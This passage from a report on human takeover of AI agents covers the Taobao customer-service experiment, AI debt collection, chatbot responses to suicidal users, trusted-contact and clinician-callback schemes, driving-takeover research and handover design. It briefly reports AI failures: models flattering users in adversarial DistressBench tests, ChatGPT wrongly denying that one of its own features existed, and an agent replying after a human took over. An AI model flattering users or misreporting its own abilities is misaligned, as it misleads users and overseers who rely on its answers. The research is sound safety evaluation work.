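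Pay may also have reduced workers' effort. For most chats, Alibaba multiplied a worker's pay by a bonus for quality, but for chats that suited the agent it paid by volume alone. A worker handling one angry customer and two ordinary ones therefore earned more by giving the ordinary customers good service. The same rule applied whatever triggered the takeover, so it can't by itself explain why emotional alarms were different. It could explain why workers gave up on difficult chats, since spending longer on them earned nothing extra. Lu recommends extra training, incentives and recognition for people who do this work. Alibaba could test whether pay or morale was responsible by offering a random half of its supervisors a bonus for satisfied customers after a takeover.

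Supervisors' effort also cannot explain the whole fall in ratings. When supervisors stepped in on their own judgement, they worked about as hard as they did after technical alarms, yet ratings still fell by half a point.

### Was timing the cause?

Alibaba randomised the workers but not the takeovers. An alarm or a supervisor triggered each takeover, and both the selection of chats and the timing depended on how the chats were going.

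The matching doesn't solve this problem, because it uses only the customer's first message and facts known before the chat began. Suppose 10 percent of customers with a refund problem become angry whoever answers them and rate the chat 2, while the rest rate it 4. The control chats will average 3.8, because they include both kinds of customer. The chats with an emotional alarm will average 2, because only the angry customers set it off. The comparison will then show a loss of 1.8 points even if neither the agent nor the takeover made any difference.

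Customers' opening messages did not predict well which chats would go wrong. On a scale from 1 (neutral) to 5, customers whose chats later set off the emotional alarm started at an average of 1.73, slightly calmer than the 1.84 of those whose chats set off the technical alarm. This fits the view that frustration builds up during the conversation. It also means that matching on the first message can't identify control customers who were about to become equally frustrated. A fairer comparison would run the same alarm over the control workers' transcripts and use the chats it flagged.

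The comparison between emotional alarms and supervisors' own takeovers has another weakness. Alibaba's records don't show whether a supervisor stepped in over a technical problem or an emotional one, and the researchers' reading of the chats suggests both. If 56 percent of these takeovers were for emotional problems and 44 percent for technical ones, and each kind had the same effect on ratings as the corresponding alarm, the average loss would be 0.52 points, almost exactly what the researchers found. The smaller loss after supervisors' own takeovers could therefore come entirely from a different mix of problems, with no benefit from arriving early.

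Few customers left a rating, which makes the comparison even less certain. The estimate for emotional alarms uses 446 rated chats and the one for supervisors' own takeovers uses 418, both including control chats. The two estimates differ by 0.40 points, with a margin of error of roughly 0.50 points. About 23 percent of the chats in the emotional comparison had a rating, compared with 15 to 17 percent in the others. If angry customers are more likely to leave a rating, the average will exaggerate how unhappy the whole group was.

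Repeat contact is better evidence in favour of the takeovers that supervisors started themselves, because the researchers could observe it for every chat. It rose by 6.0 points after emotional alarms and fell by 3.2 after supervisors stepped in, a gap of 9.2 points with a margin of error of about 5.6. Repeat contact didn't fall after either technical or emotional alarms, so a mix of those two kinds of problem wouldn't explain the fall. However, supervisors may have chosen chats with problems they already knew how to fix. A worker who has just sorted out one customer's missing voucher will quickly recognise the same problem in another chat and probably handle it well, whether they take over in the second round or the sixth.

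### The chats that nobody took over

Customers whose chats stayed with the agent gave ratings 0.858 points lower than the control group, a drop nearly as large as the one after an emotional alarm. These chats should have been the easy ones, since neither alarm had gone off and no supervisor had seen a reason to step in. Comparing only these chats with the control group should therefore have made the agent look better than it was.

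These customers were no more likely to come back, so Wang and colleagues suggest that they disliked how the agent communicated, even though it solved as many problems. Some may also have been frustrated without setting off the alarm. Either way, a takeover can't have lowered their ratings, because their chats had none. When each group's change in rating is weighted by its share of chats, the chats without a takeover account for about two-thirds of the total fall. Better-timed takeovers would leave most of that dissatisfaction in place unless supervisors also took over many more chats.

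The experiment also had no group in which an alarm went off and no one responded. Customers in the control group dealt with a person from the first message, so the results compare a supervised AI agent with a person working alone, not the effect of a takeover once the agent is already struggling. A late takeover may have spared some customers an even worse experience, or it may have achieved nothing. To find out, an operator would have to randomly vary whether or how soon a person responds to the same alarm.

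### What the ratings leave out

Ratings at the end of a chat measure customers' satisfaction rather than their trust in the agent. Repeat contact is a measure of behaviour, but it is a poor measure of reliance, since customers may return because their problem wasn't solved or stay away because they gave up.

Wang and colleagues don't report that customers were told when a person took over. In the refund chat they reproduce, the worker opens by asking the customer to wait, without mentioning that anyone new has joined. Some or all of the takeovers may therefore have been hidden. If so, customers who had started to doubt that they were talking to a person could have kept doubting it after one took over, and telling them about the takeover might have led to different results.

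The agent was also a system from 2024, and people had to take over 65 percent of its matched chats. Newer assistants may need much less help. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports that a newer assistant handed off about 8 percent of chats to people in a live test. The two figures come from different services and measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show how much the technology has improved. The size of the effects on Taobao is likely to be out of date, but it is probably still hard to calm someone who has already lost patience.

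### Other evidence on timing

Other field studies support parts of the timing explanation, but none of those described here randomised when a person took over a live conversation.

The closest randomised evidence comes from debt collection, where people replaced an AI caller between phone calls. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese lender that randomly assigned some overdue borrowers to AI callers through day 5 after the missed payment and to human callers from day 6, and others to human callers throughout. By day 5, the AI callers had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount than human callers had. After people took over, the gap shrank to 2 points by day 10 and 0.8 by day 30, but was still 0.7 after a year. Borrowers who had started with an AI caller were also 2.3 percentage points more likely to miss their next monthly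 payment.

So a takeover recovered most of what the AI caller had lost, but not all of it. Choi and colleagues checked whether any weak start would do similar damage. Borrowers whose first call came from an inexperienced person or fell on a weekend also repaid less at first, but they caught up within days. This suggests that starting with the AI was particularly damaging, though the comparison isn't quite fair because those human callers were still much more effective than the AI.

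This case is related to the Taobao result but doesn't test it directly. The AI callers followed a script in an obviously synthetic voice, and borrowers had not asked for help. Every borrower in the randomised group also switched to a human caller on the same day. In most of the lender's other large cases, people took over between day 2 and day 6, depending partly on the borrower and the debt. Comparing those cases might show the effect of each extra day with the AI, but Choi and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

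Their data also suggest that comparing takeovers over time can be misleading. When the lender improved its AI callers in 2021, the AI collected 3 percentage points more in the first five days, but human callers then collected 3 points less on day 6 because the better AI had left them with harder cases. An operator that upgrades its agent may likewise see worse results after takeovers, even though its supervisors are as good as before.

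In customer service, stepping in early is different from replying quickly. Zhang and Narayandas ran a year-long experiment with 138 staff and more than 250,000 conversations, in which software suggested replies for the staff to send. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, customers who came to a person after a chatbot had failed became suspicious if replies arrived too fast, because they thought they were still talking to a bot. Slower replies improved their mood. The suggestions also did little for people with repeat complaints, such as recurring delivery problems, because kinder messages didn't fix the underlying problem. Similarly, some emotional alarms on Taobao may come from customers who are angry about something the worker can't change, so stepping in four rounds earlier wouldn't help.

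Customers can also start a takeover themselves if they know that a person is available. Research by Dootson at QUT, an Australian university, found that customers reacted aggressively when a chatbot failed and told them only late in the conversation that they could speak to a person. Dootson recommends mentioning the option early. Her research concerns when customers hear about the option, not when a person takes over, but an early mention would let customers ask for help before an alarm detects their frustration.

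### Getting people there sooner

An operator can try to intervene earlier by making its sentiment alarm more sensitive, although this will cause more false alarms, or by giving supervisors more time to watch. Wang and colleagues suggest that dedicated supervisors might notice trouble sooner than workers who also have their own customers, but Alibaba didn't test this. Dedicated supervisors would spend their days with customers the agent had already annoyed, and could lose touch with ordinary service work. The operator might also lose the improvement that Taobao saw in the workers' other chats.

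## Taking over when a user may be in danger

On Taobao, a late takeover at worst left a customer angry and their problem unsolved. Some people who talk to AI agents are at risk of suicide or violence. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports an estimate, based on OpenAI's data, that more than a million people discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT each week. Even a small risk of suicide or violence justifies some response, so the operator mainly has to decide which one. Responses that bring in another person may do more good, but they need staff, and some go against what the user wants.

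### Six ways to respond

The table lists the main responses from the least to the most intrusive.

| Response | What the user has to do | What staff have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive reply | Keep talking to the agent | Nothing during the conversation |
| Referral | Contact the service and explain the situation again | Keep the numbers and links correct for each country |
| Warm transfer | Agree to it and stay until someone answers | Have a counsellor free and pass on what the user has said |
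| Alert to a chosen contact | Name someone in advance, who must accept | Check the conversation before the alert goes out |
| Call from a clinician | Give a phone number and answer it | Have trained clinicians on duty who can assess the danger |
| Emergency services | Nothing, and the user may object | Judge that the danger is immediate and find out where the user is |

Only the warm transfer normally leads to a takeover. A clinician's call is a takeover if it replaces the agent in a live conversation, but a follow-up if the conversation has ended.

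The order can depend on the kind of danger. *AI-Enabled First-Response Support After Sexual and Gender-Based Violence* (Bailo, Carsana and colleagues, 2026) points out that survivors often share devices with an abuser or live under surveillance, so any digital trace may put them at risk. For them, a text message from a clinician could be more dangerous than a transfer inside the chat. The bank faced a similar problem because the man on the phone might have been listening to every message.

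### What chatbots do by themselves

A model can give supportive replies and referrals without staff on duty, so researchers can test these on the model alone. For *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) had licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors write the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. For each conversation, a clinician approved a checklist of what a good reply should contain, with more weight on the important items. The researchers ran 25 models on the conversations. Three language models marked the replies, and their majority verdict matched the clinicians' marks more closely than the clinicians matched one another.

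The best model earned 88.4 percent of the available weight, and the median model earned 71.4 percent. Models rarely produced harmful content, with a median pass rate of 94.5 percent on that part of the checklist, but the median for calming the situation was only 46 percent. The best model scored 74.6 percent on calming, so current technology can do better than the median.

Models were also better at recognising a crisis than at acting on it. In 35.3 percent of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one step that the clinicians wanted for getting help, such as naming a particular crisis service. In most of those conversations the model still offered some way to reach a person, but in 18 percent it offered none in the final reply, and in 5.5 percent it offered none at any point. Those shares are about 6 and 2 percent of all the conversations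 where a model fully recognised the crisis.

An operator therefore shouldn't assume that a model that detects a crisis will also arrange help. The operator could use separate software to show the local crisis line whenever the model detects a crisis, so that the referral doesn't depend on the model's wording.

Models scored lower on conversations with several user messages (68.5 percent) than on those with one (74.2 percent). Rein and colleagues also collected 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers tried to make one small model fail. The testers recorded at least one violation in 18 of them. The most common was going along with the user to please them. Operators can't infer from this how often ordinary long conversations go wrong, but a single test message isn't enough to show that an agent is safe.

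Other tests have found problems with the referrals themselves. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of 29 chatbots in which most offered emergency resources but often got the details wrong. It also describes tests in which chatbots showed crisis numbers to people at lower risk and missed more obvious cases. All these tests use invented users, so they can measure whether a chatbot gives out the right number but not whether anyone calls it.

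### Why a phone number may not be enough

A referral leaves the next step to someone who may be exhausted, ashamed or frightened. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani and Nguyen, 2025) surveyed 53 people who had turned to an AI agent during a mental health crisis. Many did so because they couldn't get professional help or were afraid of burdening others. According to Zuromski and colleagues, none of these people reported using a crisis line, although chatbots had referred them to one, and some found the referral distressing.

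The survey covered people who had already chosen an AI over a person, so it probably missed those who called the number they were given and stopped using the chatbot. It shows that an operator can't assume that a user who gets a referral also gets help, but it doesn't show that referrals never work.

OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* describes how the software can respond to signs of distress by showing a short message with local helplines, which the user can reach in one click. The helplines are independent organisations, and OpenAI doesn't share the conversation with them, so a user who has already explained what is wrong has to explain it again to someone new.

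People who call a crisis line may have to wait for a counsellor. *Utilization and Operational Performance of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline* (Toro Ruilowa, Chea and colleagues, 2026) examined monthly figures for Nevada's part of 988, the US crisis number. From January to November 2025, the service sent 42,268 calls to centres in the state. The average wait was about 26 seconds, yet callers hung up before reaching a counsellor in 10.5 to 12.1 percent of calls each month, or roughly 4,800 calls in total. The figures don't show why people hung up or whether they called back.

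Text services can have much longer queues. In *Crisis-line workers’ perspectives on AI in suicide prevention*, Greaves and Colucci (2025) interviewed 13 volunteers and staff at Shout, a British text line. One volunteer imagined a person at risk facing a four-hour queue and giving up, and thought talking to an AI would probably be safer than talking to nobody. By the same reasoning, an operator could keep the AI in the conversation during a transfer until a counsellor has replied.

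The Nevada callers gave up before they had spoken to anyone. A call lost in transfer is different because the person has already told one helper what is wrong. Toro Ruilowa and colleagues didn't measure such losses, and the 11 percent can't be used to estimate them. Someone being transferred might wait longer because they have already begun to talk, or leave sooner because they feel that the first helper wanted to be rid of them.

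### Warm transfers from chatbots are untested

A warm transfer would remove several of these obstacles. Zuromski and colleagues propose studying such transfers for young people and list problems an operator would have to solve first, including what to do when no counsellor is free and who is legally responsible for the user.

No one had yet tested whether warm transfers from chatbots improve outcomes when Zuromski and colleagues named the question a research priority in August 2026. They treat it as open even though they work at Crisis Text Line, an American service of the kind that would receive such transfers. The evidence is just as thin for survivors of violence. Bailo and colleagues found 27 publications on AI tools for people seeking help after sexual or gender-based violence, and none reported a test of a tool inside a working service with a documented handover to people.

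Warm transfers may help, since they ask less of the user and don't make them repeat a painful story. A volunteer at Shout told Greaves and Colucci that some texters who no longer care about themselves still don't want to let down the person on the other end. If the volunteer is right, a human counsellor can help some users in a way that even a very good AI reply can't.

But a warm transfer doesn't persuade someone who is unwilling to talk to a person. Some people choose a chatbot because it isn't a person, and they may leave as soon as it offers to transfer them. Zuromski and colleagues report that, outside chatbots, programmes that ask people what is stopping them from using a crisis service, and then address that concern, have shown promise. A chatbot could try this before offering a transfer, though nobody has tested whether it would work in that setting.

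In the research that Zuromski and colleagues reviewed, text-based crisis services staffed by people reduced distress in the short term, but there wasn't enough evidence to say whether they reduced suicidal thoughts and behaviour. A trial of warm transfers could therefore show many more users reaching a counsellor but no clear change in what happens to them afterwards.

### Alerting someone the user has chosen

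An operator without counsellors can contact someone the user already trusts. OpenAI began offering this in May 2026 and explains the procedure in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). An adult user names one other adult in the settings. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept it. If they decline or don't reply, the feature stays off until the user finds someone else.

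Once the feature is on, automated monitoring looks for conversations about self-harm that suggest a serious safety concern. When it finds one, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify their contact. It also encourages the user to reach out to that person themselves and suggests ways to start the conversation. A small team of trained reviewers then reads the case, and OpenAI aims to finish this review in under an hour.

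If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message by email, text or in the app. The message gives the general reason for concern and asks the contact to check in. It includes no details or transcript of the chat.

OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* promises that no reviewer will read the conversation for this purpose, and no alert will go out, unless the user has seen the warning. The user therefore always knows that an alert is possible before it happens. They may call their trusted contact first, as OpenAI hopes, or they may stop writing.

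The reviewers never speak to the user, so this isn't a takeover. The final step depends on an untrained friend or relative. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises that person to ask directly about suicide, listen without judging and call emergency services if the danger seems immediate. If they can't reach the user, it suggests trying another way or asking someone else to check. A contact who is asleep when the message arrives can't do any of this, and OpenAI states that the feature is not an emergency service.

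The feature also protects only people who have set it up, and in September 2026 NPR found that it was easy to miss. The reporter already used ChatGPT but had never seen the feature mentioned, and neither had an editor or several other users. A colleague then opened a new account and saw no mention of trusted contacts during sign-up. When the colleague asked about the feature by voice, ChatGPT first said it didn't see such a feature and suggested that another app might have it, then corrected itself after further questions.

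OpenAI told NPR that the feature wasn't yet available in voice conversations, and that ChatGPT may suggest it to people who type about suicidal thoughts. The company described adoption as good but gave no figures. NPR's check covered only a few people, so it can't show how many users have a contact. It suggests that many will either never hear of the feature or first hear of it when they are already in distress.

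A crisis is a bad time to add a contact. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that ideally everyone would be offered the option before an emergency. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who tried it, found the steps simple but thought they might be harder for someone very upset. Another psychologist, Jennifer Lockman, pointed out that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, which could make them reluctant to name anyone. The contact also has to accept, so a user who adds one at the height of a crisis may get no immediate protection from it.

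### When clinicians call the user

*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) reports what happened when clinicians followed up with users of Sona, a mental health chatbot that people can speak or type to. The researchers recruited American adults through two websites that find participants for research, and ran the study in two phases with different people. The second phase included only people with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety.

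Everyone filled in a depression questionnaire. One question asked how often they had thought of being better off dead or of hurting themselves, and any answer above "not at all" triggered an alert. The user immediately saw a message saying that someone from the team would contact them, along with crisis numbers they could use at any time. Clinicians received the alert in a shared Slack channel, and the first one free marked it as taken and phoned the user. The clinician asked a short set of standard questions to judge the danger and, where needed, helped the user write a safety plan.

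The second phase added another trigger. After each conversation ended, a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, read the whole transcript and raised an alert if it found signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or imminent danger to others.

| | Phase 1 (from April 2026) | Phase 2 (from July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| People who completed the questionnaire | 624 | 650 |
| Triggers | Questionnaire | Questionnaire or conversation |
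| Clinicians on duty | Weekdays, 8 am to 7:30 pm | Day and night, five days a week |
| Ways of making contact | Phone, then email | Phone, text message and email |
| People with at least one alert | 81 (13%) | 172 (26.5%) |
| Alerts | 81 | 284 |
| Average time to first attempt | 11.2 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| People reached | 25 (31%) | 73 (42%) |

Of the 284 alerts in the second phase, 234 came from the questionnaire and 50 from conversations. Glasner and colleagues could calculate the time to the first attempt for only 91 of the 284, so the true average may be different.

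No clinician took over a live conversation. The model read each transcript only after the conversation had ended, so the 50 conversation alerts led to follow-up calls. While the user was still talking, only Sona responded. It had instructions to respond to direct disclosures and to ask about safety when several indirect warning signs appeared together. The 11 minutes run from the alert to a clinician's first attempt at contact, which in most cases did not lead to a conversation. Someone who mentioned suicidal thoughts two minutes into a half-hour conversation would have waited another 28 minutes before that period began.

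Clinicians reached more people in the second phase, and text messages probably helped. Of the 98 successful contacts, 28 came by text and 58 by phone. But people in the second phase also had more symptoms, clinicians worked longer hours, and many users triggered several alerts over 30 days, which gave clinicians more chances to reach them. The improvement was much smaller when counted by alert instead of by person. Clinicians made contact after 31 percent of alerts in the first phase and 35 percent in the second.

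Many of the people the clinicians never reached kept talking to the chatbot, Sona. Across the two phases, 103 of them had 990 more conversations with it. This is the best argument in the study for a real takeover, because someone who ignores an email or a call from an unknown number might reply to a clinician who joins the chat they are already in. Glasner and colleagues didn't try this, but they suggest the chatbot could deliver follow-up questions.

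In a separate test on conversations labelled by experts, the detection model raised an alert for all 58 with ongoing suicidal thoughts and for 2 of the 309 without. Those 309 contained no warning signs, so the test left out the ambiguous cases where false alarms are most likely. The researchers also couldn't work out how many disclosures the model missed in actual use.

Most alerts were not emergencies, as expected with a low threshold. Of 71 completed assessments in the second phase, 30 were negative, 40 found some risk but no current suicidal thoughts, and one found immediate risk. At least 60 percent of the people reached in each phase were already receiving mental health care. Glasner and colleagues suggest that contacting these people's therapists may sometimes be better than calling emergency services.

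### How the calls changed views of the app

Glasner and colleagues interviewed seven participants from the second phase, each of whom received $50. Several said they appreciated the contact, even when they hadn't felt they needed it, and some said it made them trust Sona more. One respected the app more because what they told the AI was "in a way, being monitored". Another was reassured that there was a person behind the software.

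These interviews are the study's closest evidence on trust, but they are weak. Seven people described their own change of mind, and nobody measured trust before and after the call. The interviews also left out the 99 people clinicians never reached, some of whom may have avoided the call because they disliked the idea. The study is closer to an operator's account of its work than to an independent evaluation, because it describes Sona's own safety procedure and the researchers' listed affiliations include a company, Digital Therapeutics, Inc.

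The extra trust may not be well calibrated either. A user who thinks someone is watching may rely on Sona to get help, but clinicians weren't on duty at weekends, when 8 of the 50 conversation alerts arrived. The bank's customers made a similar mistake when they stopped checking the agent's answers.

Participants were also surprised by the call, including some who remembered reading that a clinician might phone. One had expected only an automated message. Another felt uneasy about giving emergency contacts' numbers to an unexpected caller. That caution is sensible, and it is also a reason to prepare people better. Participants suggested a separate page at sign-up, outside the terms of service, and an estimate of how soon the call would come.

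### Stepping in without consent

One of Sona's 365 alerts led to a call to emergency services. The participant had triggered an alert at the start of the study, but clinicians couldn't reach them by phone, email or text. A month later, they triggered another. They didn't answer the phone but replied by text, describing current suicidal thoughts and a concrete plan. They declined a fuller assessment and a safety plan, and the clinician couldn't reach their emergency contact.

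The clinician then asked the county crisis service to check on the participant, and the service sent local police. The participant denied any intention of suicide to the officers, received information about local services and was not taken to hospital. The danger may have passed by then, or the clinician may have overestimated it. The participant may also have been unwilling to tell a police officer what they had told a clinician by text. Glasner and colleagues treat the case as a success for the procedure, but nobody can know what would have happened without the visit.

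The case for acting without consent is strongest when the agent is the only one who knows the user is in danger. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot, but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend, and later died by suicide. A referral would have depended on whether she was willing to tell someone else. An operator that waits for permission in such a case may be respecting a decision the person would not have made a week later.

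The case against taking over is that people may stop confiding in the agent. A volunteer at Shout told Greaves and Colucci that people fear the service will call the police, an ambulance or their school. This is one worker's impression, and the interviews include no figures for how often a crisis line contacts emergency services against someone's wishes. Zuromski and colleagues list fear of being put in hospital among the reasons people avoid help, along with young people's fear that their parents will find out. Some parents are a danger to their child, so telling them can make things worse.

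Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 people at risk confide in an agent, and supportive replies and referrals prevent serious harm to 20 of them. The operator then starts to call emergency services for the 10 who are in immediate danger, without consent if necessary, and this prevents harm to 5 more. If 200 people now keep their thoughts to themselves and get no help, and the other 800 benefit at the same rates as before, replies and referrals protect 16 people and emergency calls protect 4. That total of 20 is the same as before the policy, and if more than 20 percent of people no longer confide in the agent, the total is lower than before.

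In general, the policy breaks even when the share of users who fall silent is g/(b + g), where b is the number helped by replies and referrals alone and g is the number helped by acting without consent. If replies and referrals had helped only 5 people, half of the users could fall silent before the policy did net harm. The case for sending someone is therefore stronger when agents do less good by talking. The calculation assumes that the users who fall silent are typical of the whole group. If the 10 people in immediate danger are the most likely to hide it, the policy can do net harm with far fewer than 200 lost disclosures.

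Nobody has measured these quantities for chatbots. Glasner and colleagues caution that their participants may have underreported suicidal thoughts because they knew an honest answer might lead to a phone call. Everyone in the study was told this, so there is no group to compare them with. Many people kept using Sona after an alert, but they may have been more careful about what they told it.

An operator can try to lose fewer disclosures by asking for the user's agreement first and acting without it only when the danger seems immediate. Crisis lines describe a similar approach. According to OpenAI's help page, which a helpline partner helped write, the listener will try to work with the person before involving emergency services. Glasner and colleagues likewise suggest reserving direct calls for more serious disclosures. Users would also need to know the rule, and the Sona interviews suggest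 that telling them once isn't enough. Although a warning that users never took in can't have deterred them from disclosing, they can hardly have agreed to the call.

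## Preparing the supervisor and passing the conversation over and back

A supervisor who takes over after an alarm may not have read any of the conversation. On Taobao, supervisors were busy with their own customers when they were passed a chat after an alarm. The bank's supervisor would open the £2,400 payment while the customer waited, perhaps with a fraudster on the phone. Researchers have hardly studied how people prepare to take over from an AI agent, so most of the evidence here comes from industrial plants and cars.

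### Why watching is poor preparation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the problem in plants where a computer runs the process and a person takes over when something goes wrong. People who run a process by hand know the current readings, and they have also worked out what will probably happen next and what they will do about it. This knowledge takes time to build up, so some workers came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over. A person who has to act quickly after an alarm doesn't have that time.

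Skills also fade. Someone who has spent months watching a machine may control it clumsily and struggle to tell whether a bad reading comes from a fault or from their own mistake. People usually have to take over when something unusual has happened, which is when they need the most skill.

Telling people to watch more carefully doesn't solve the problem. Bainbridge cites laboratory research in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but someone still has to notice when an alarm has failed. Some plants made workers write down the readings to keep them alert, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

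A chat supervisor has one advantage over a plant worker, which is a full transcript of what the customer and the agent wrote. Reading it can replace some of the knowledge that comes from running the conversation, but it can't replace practice. Bainbridge suggested letting workers run the process by hand for part of each shift, or giving them time on a simulator. Taobao's supervisors got practice by serving other customers. The bank's supervisors may see a payment fraud in progress only a few times a year, so they would need to rehearse with invented conversations. Bainbridge's argument also implies that the bank should spend more on training as its agent improves, because supervisors will have fewer real takeovers to learn from.

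### How quickly drivers take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time was measured from the warning or hazard until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for particular groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest drivers had received a 60-second countdown.

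| Condition | Difference in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | 1.35 s slower |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 s slower |
| Other traffic on the road | 0.49 s slower |
| Second takeover instead of first | 1.00 s faster |
| Warning by sound or vibration instead of sight alone | 1.41 s faster |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and the type of warning each come from five or fewer studies. The benefit of a previous takeover has better support and is probably the most useful result for an operator, because it suggests that even one rehearsal helps.

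Drivers who have more time use some of it to check the mirrors or adjust their position. A fast takeover is therefore not necessarily good, and may only mean that the driver was about to crash. Zhang and colleagues measured how quickly drivers took over, not how well they drove afterwards. Nearly all the studies used simulators, and the averages leave out drivers who never responded.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found a large gap in takeover times between simulators and real cars. The average across 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers was 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from Zhang and colleagues. Because the times differ this much between two kinds of driving, an operator can't use them as targets for taking over a chat.

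Their advice on how much time to allow is more useful. They add a buffer to the time the driver is likely to need. They calculated an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6 seconds from the recommendations of ten earlier studies, so most of the recommended time comes after the driver's first action. If the request comes too early, drivers may take it for a false alarm and ignore it.

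### Having control before understanding the situation

A driver can hold the wheel long before they understand the traffic around them. For *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (2017), Lu, Coster and de Winter showed 34 people animated clips of motorway traffic lasting 1 to 20 seconds. After each clip, participants placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road. Their errors about the cars' positions stopped shrinking at clip lengths of 7 to 12 seconds, but their errors about relative speeds were still shrinking at 20 seconds.

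| What the person has | In a car | In a chat |
|---|---|---|
| The controls | Hands on the wheel after about 1.5 s | The supervisor clicks a button and the agent stops |
| A first action | Braking or steering after 2.7 s on average | The supervisor sends a message |
| The layout | Positions of nearby cars after 7 to 12 s | The supervisor knows who is involved, what they want and which actions are unfinished |
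| The direction of events | Relative speeds only after 20 s or more | The supervisor knows whether the customer is growing more frightened and what they may do next |

The driving times come from different experiments, and the chat column is an inference. The stages probably take much longer in a chat. A supervisor reading 240 words a minute needs two and a half minutes for 20 messages of 30 words each and 15 seconds for a 60-word summary.

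People sometimes take over before they understand the situation. The Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) tested 97 people in driving simulators, who did something else, such as playing Tetris or reading a magazine, until the car asked them to take over. Participants with a phone often kept using it as they started to drive. They took over sooner, but without giving the road their full attention. Others took longer than the 10 seconds that the rules for automated lane-keeping allow. An operator that rewards supervisors for a fast first reply could similarly get quick messages from people who haven't read the chat.

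A situation can also keep getting worse after a person takes control. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) analysed real-road recordings of cars that steer and control their speed while the driver supervises. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5 percent of these, the shortest time to collision (the time until the two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed) was lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average margin was smallest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

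Many drivers presumably took over because the gap was closing, and brakes need time to work, so these figures don't show that the takeovers made driving more dangerous. The margin might have shrunk further if they had left the system on. The bank's supervisor also needs time to take over. The customer may confirm the payment while the supervisor is still reading, so the bank has to protect the money during those minutes too.

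### How many conversations one person can cover

A chat supervisor is more like the person in a control centre who helps a driverless car when it gets stuck. In remote driving, which resembles a full takeover of a chat, this person steers the car through the difficult stretch. In remote assistance, which resembles a whisper, they make a decision, such as which way to go round an obstacle, and the car does the driving.

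*Introducing ROADS* (2025) compared ways of doing this work at simulated road works and reported that requests went unattended for longer as the number of vehicles rose from one to four. Individual workers differed most with four vehicles. The delay depended on the task too, and people neglected requests less when the controls left more of the work to the car. So a ratio of cars to staff, or of AI agents to supervisors, means little unless the operator also knows how often requests come in and how long each one takes.

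Suppose 20 conversations an hour need a takeover, at random times, and each takes a supervisor six minutes on average. That makes two hours of work every hour, so each of four supervisors will be busy half the time on average. The Erlang C formula, which call centres use to plan staffing, gives a 17 percent chance that all four are busy when the next conversation needs one of them. If one supervisor goes to lunch, the chance that the rest are all busy rises to 44 percent, and the average wait for conversations that have to wait doubles from three minutes to six.

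The bank therefore needs a plan for when nobody is free. The alarm could automatically hold the payment and stop the agent from completing it, while the agent keeps talking to the customer until a supervisor accepts the conversation. Liang and colleagues describe automated cars that do something similar by slowing down while they ask the driver to take over. The agent should tell the customer the likely wait, and should not promise a person without checking that one is on duty. If nobody accepts within a set time, the bank can keep holding the payment and arrange to call the customer on a number it already has on file.

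### Passing the conversation over

Once a supervisor accepts, the handover has six steps. No experiment has compared this order with another, so the support for it comes from reasoning and past product failures.

The first step is to stop the agent's output. In *AI Agent*, a feature request for the messaging platform respond.io, Teo described how staff who wanted to take over had to choose their own name from a list, and the agent still replied to the last message it had received before the change. The company has since added a button that stops the agent and lets the person continue the chat.

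A takeover button can still fail if the software checks who is in charge at the wrong moment. Suppose the customer's remark about hurrying reaches the agent at 10:02:05, the supervisor takes over at 10:02:07 and the agent finishes its reply at 10:02:09. If the software checks only when the agent starts to write, the customer will receive "Shall I send the payment now?" two seconds after the takeover. The software needs to check again immediately before it sends a message or carries out an action, and discard the agent's pending messages and actions if the supervisor has taken over.

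Next, the supervisor settles the unfinished actions. The agent has prepared the payment but hasn't sent it. The supervisor should confirm this in the payment system, because the agent may have sent an instruction and never received the reply. If the payment system doesn't respond, the supervisor should assume the money may have gone and not create the payment again, because the customer could then pay twice. The bank also has to apply the hold to the payment itself. If it stops only the agent, the customer can still press the confirm button while the man on the phone tells them where to find it.

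The third step is to pass on the history with a short summary. Xu proposes giving the person the full conversation, the user's original request, any partial results and the state of the task. The summary would cover what the agent was trying to do and why it couldn't continue.

A supervisor in a hurry may read only the agent's summary, which will probably repeat the agent's mistakes. If the agent mistook the man for a builder, it might write "Customer is paying a deposit for building work and wants to finish quickly". A supervisor who read only that could release the money to a fraudster.

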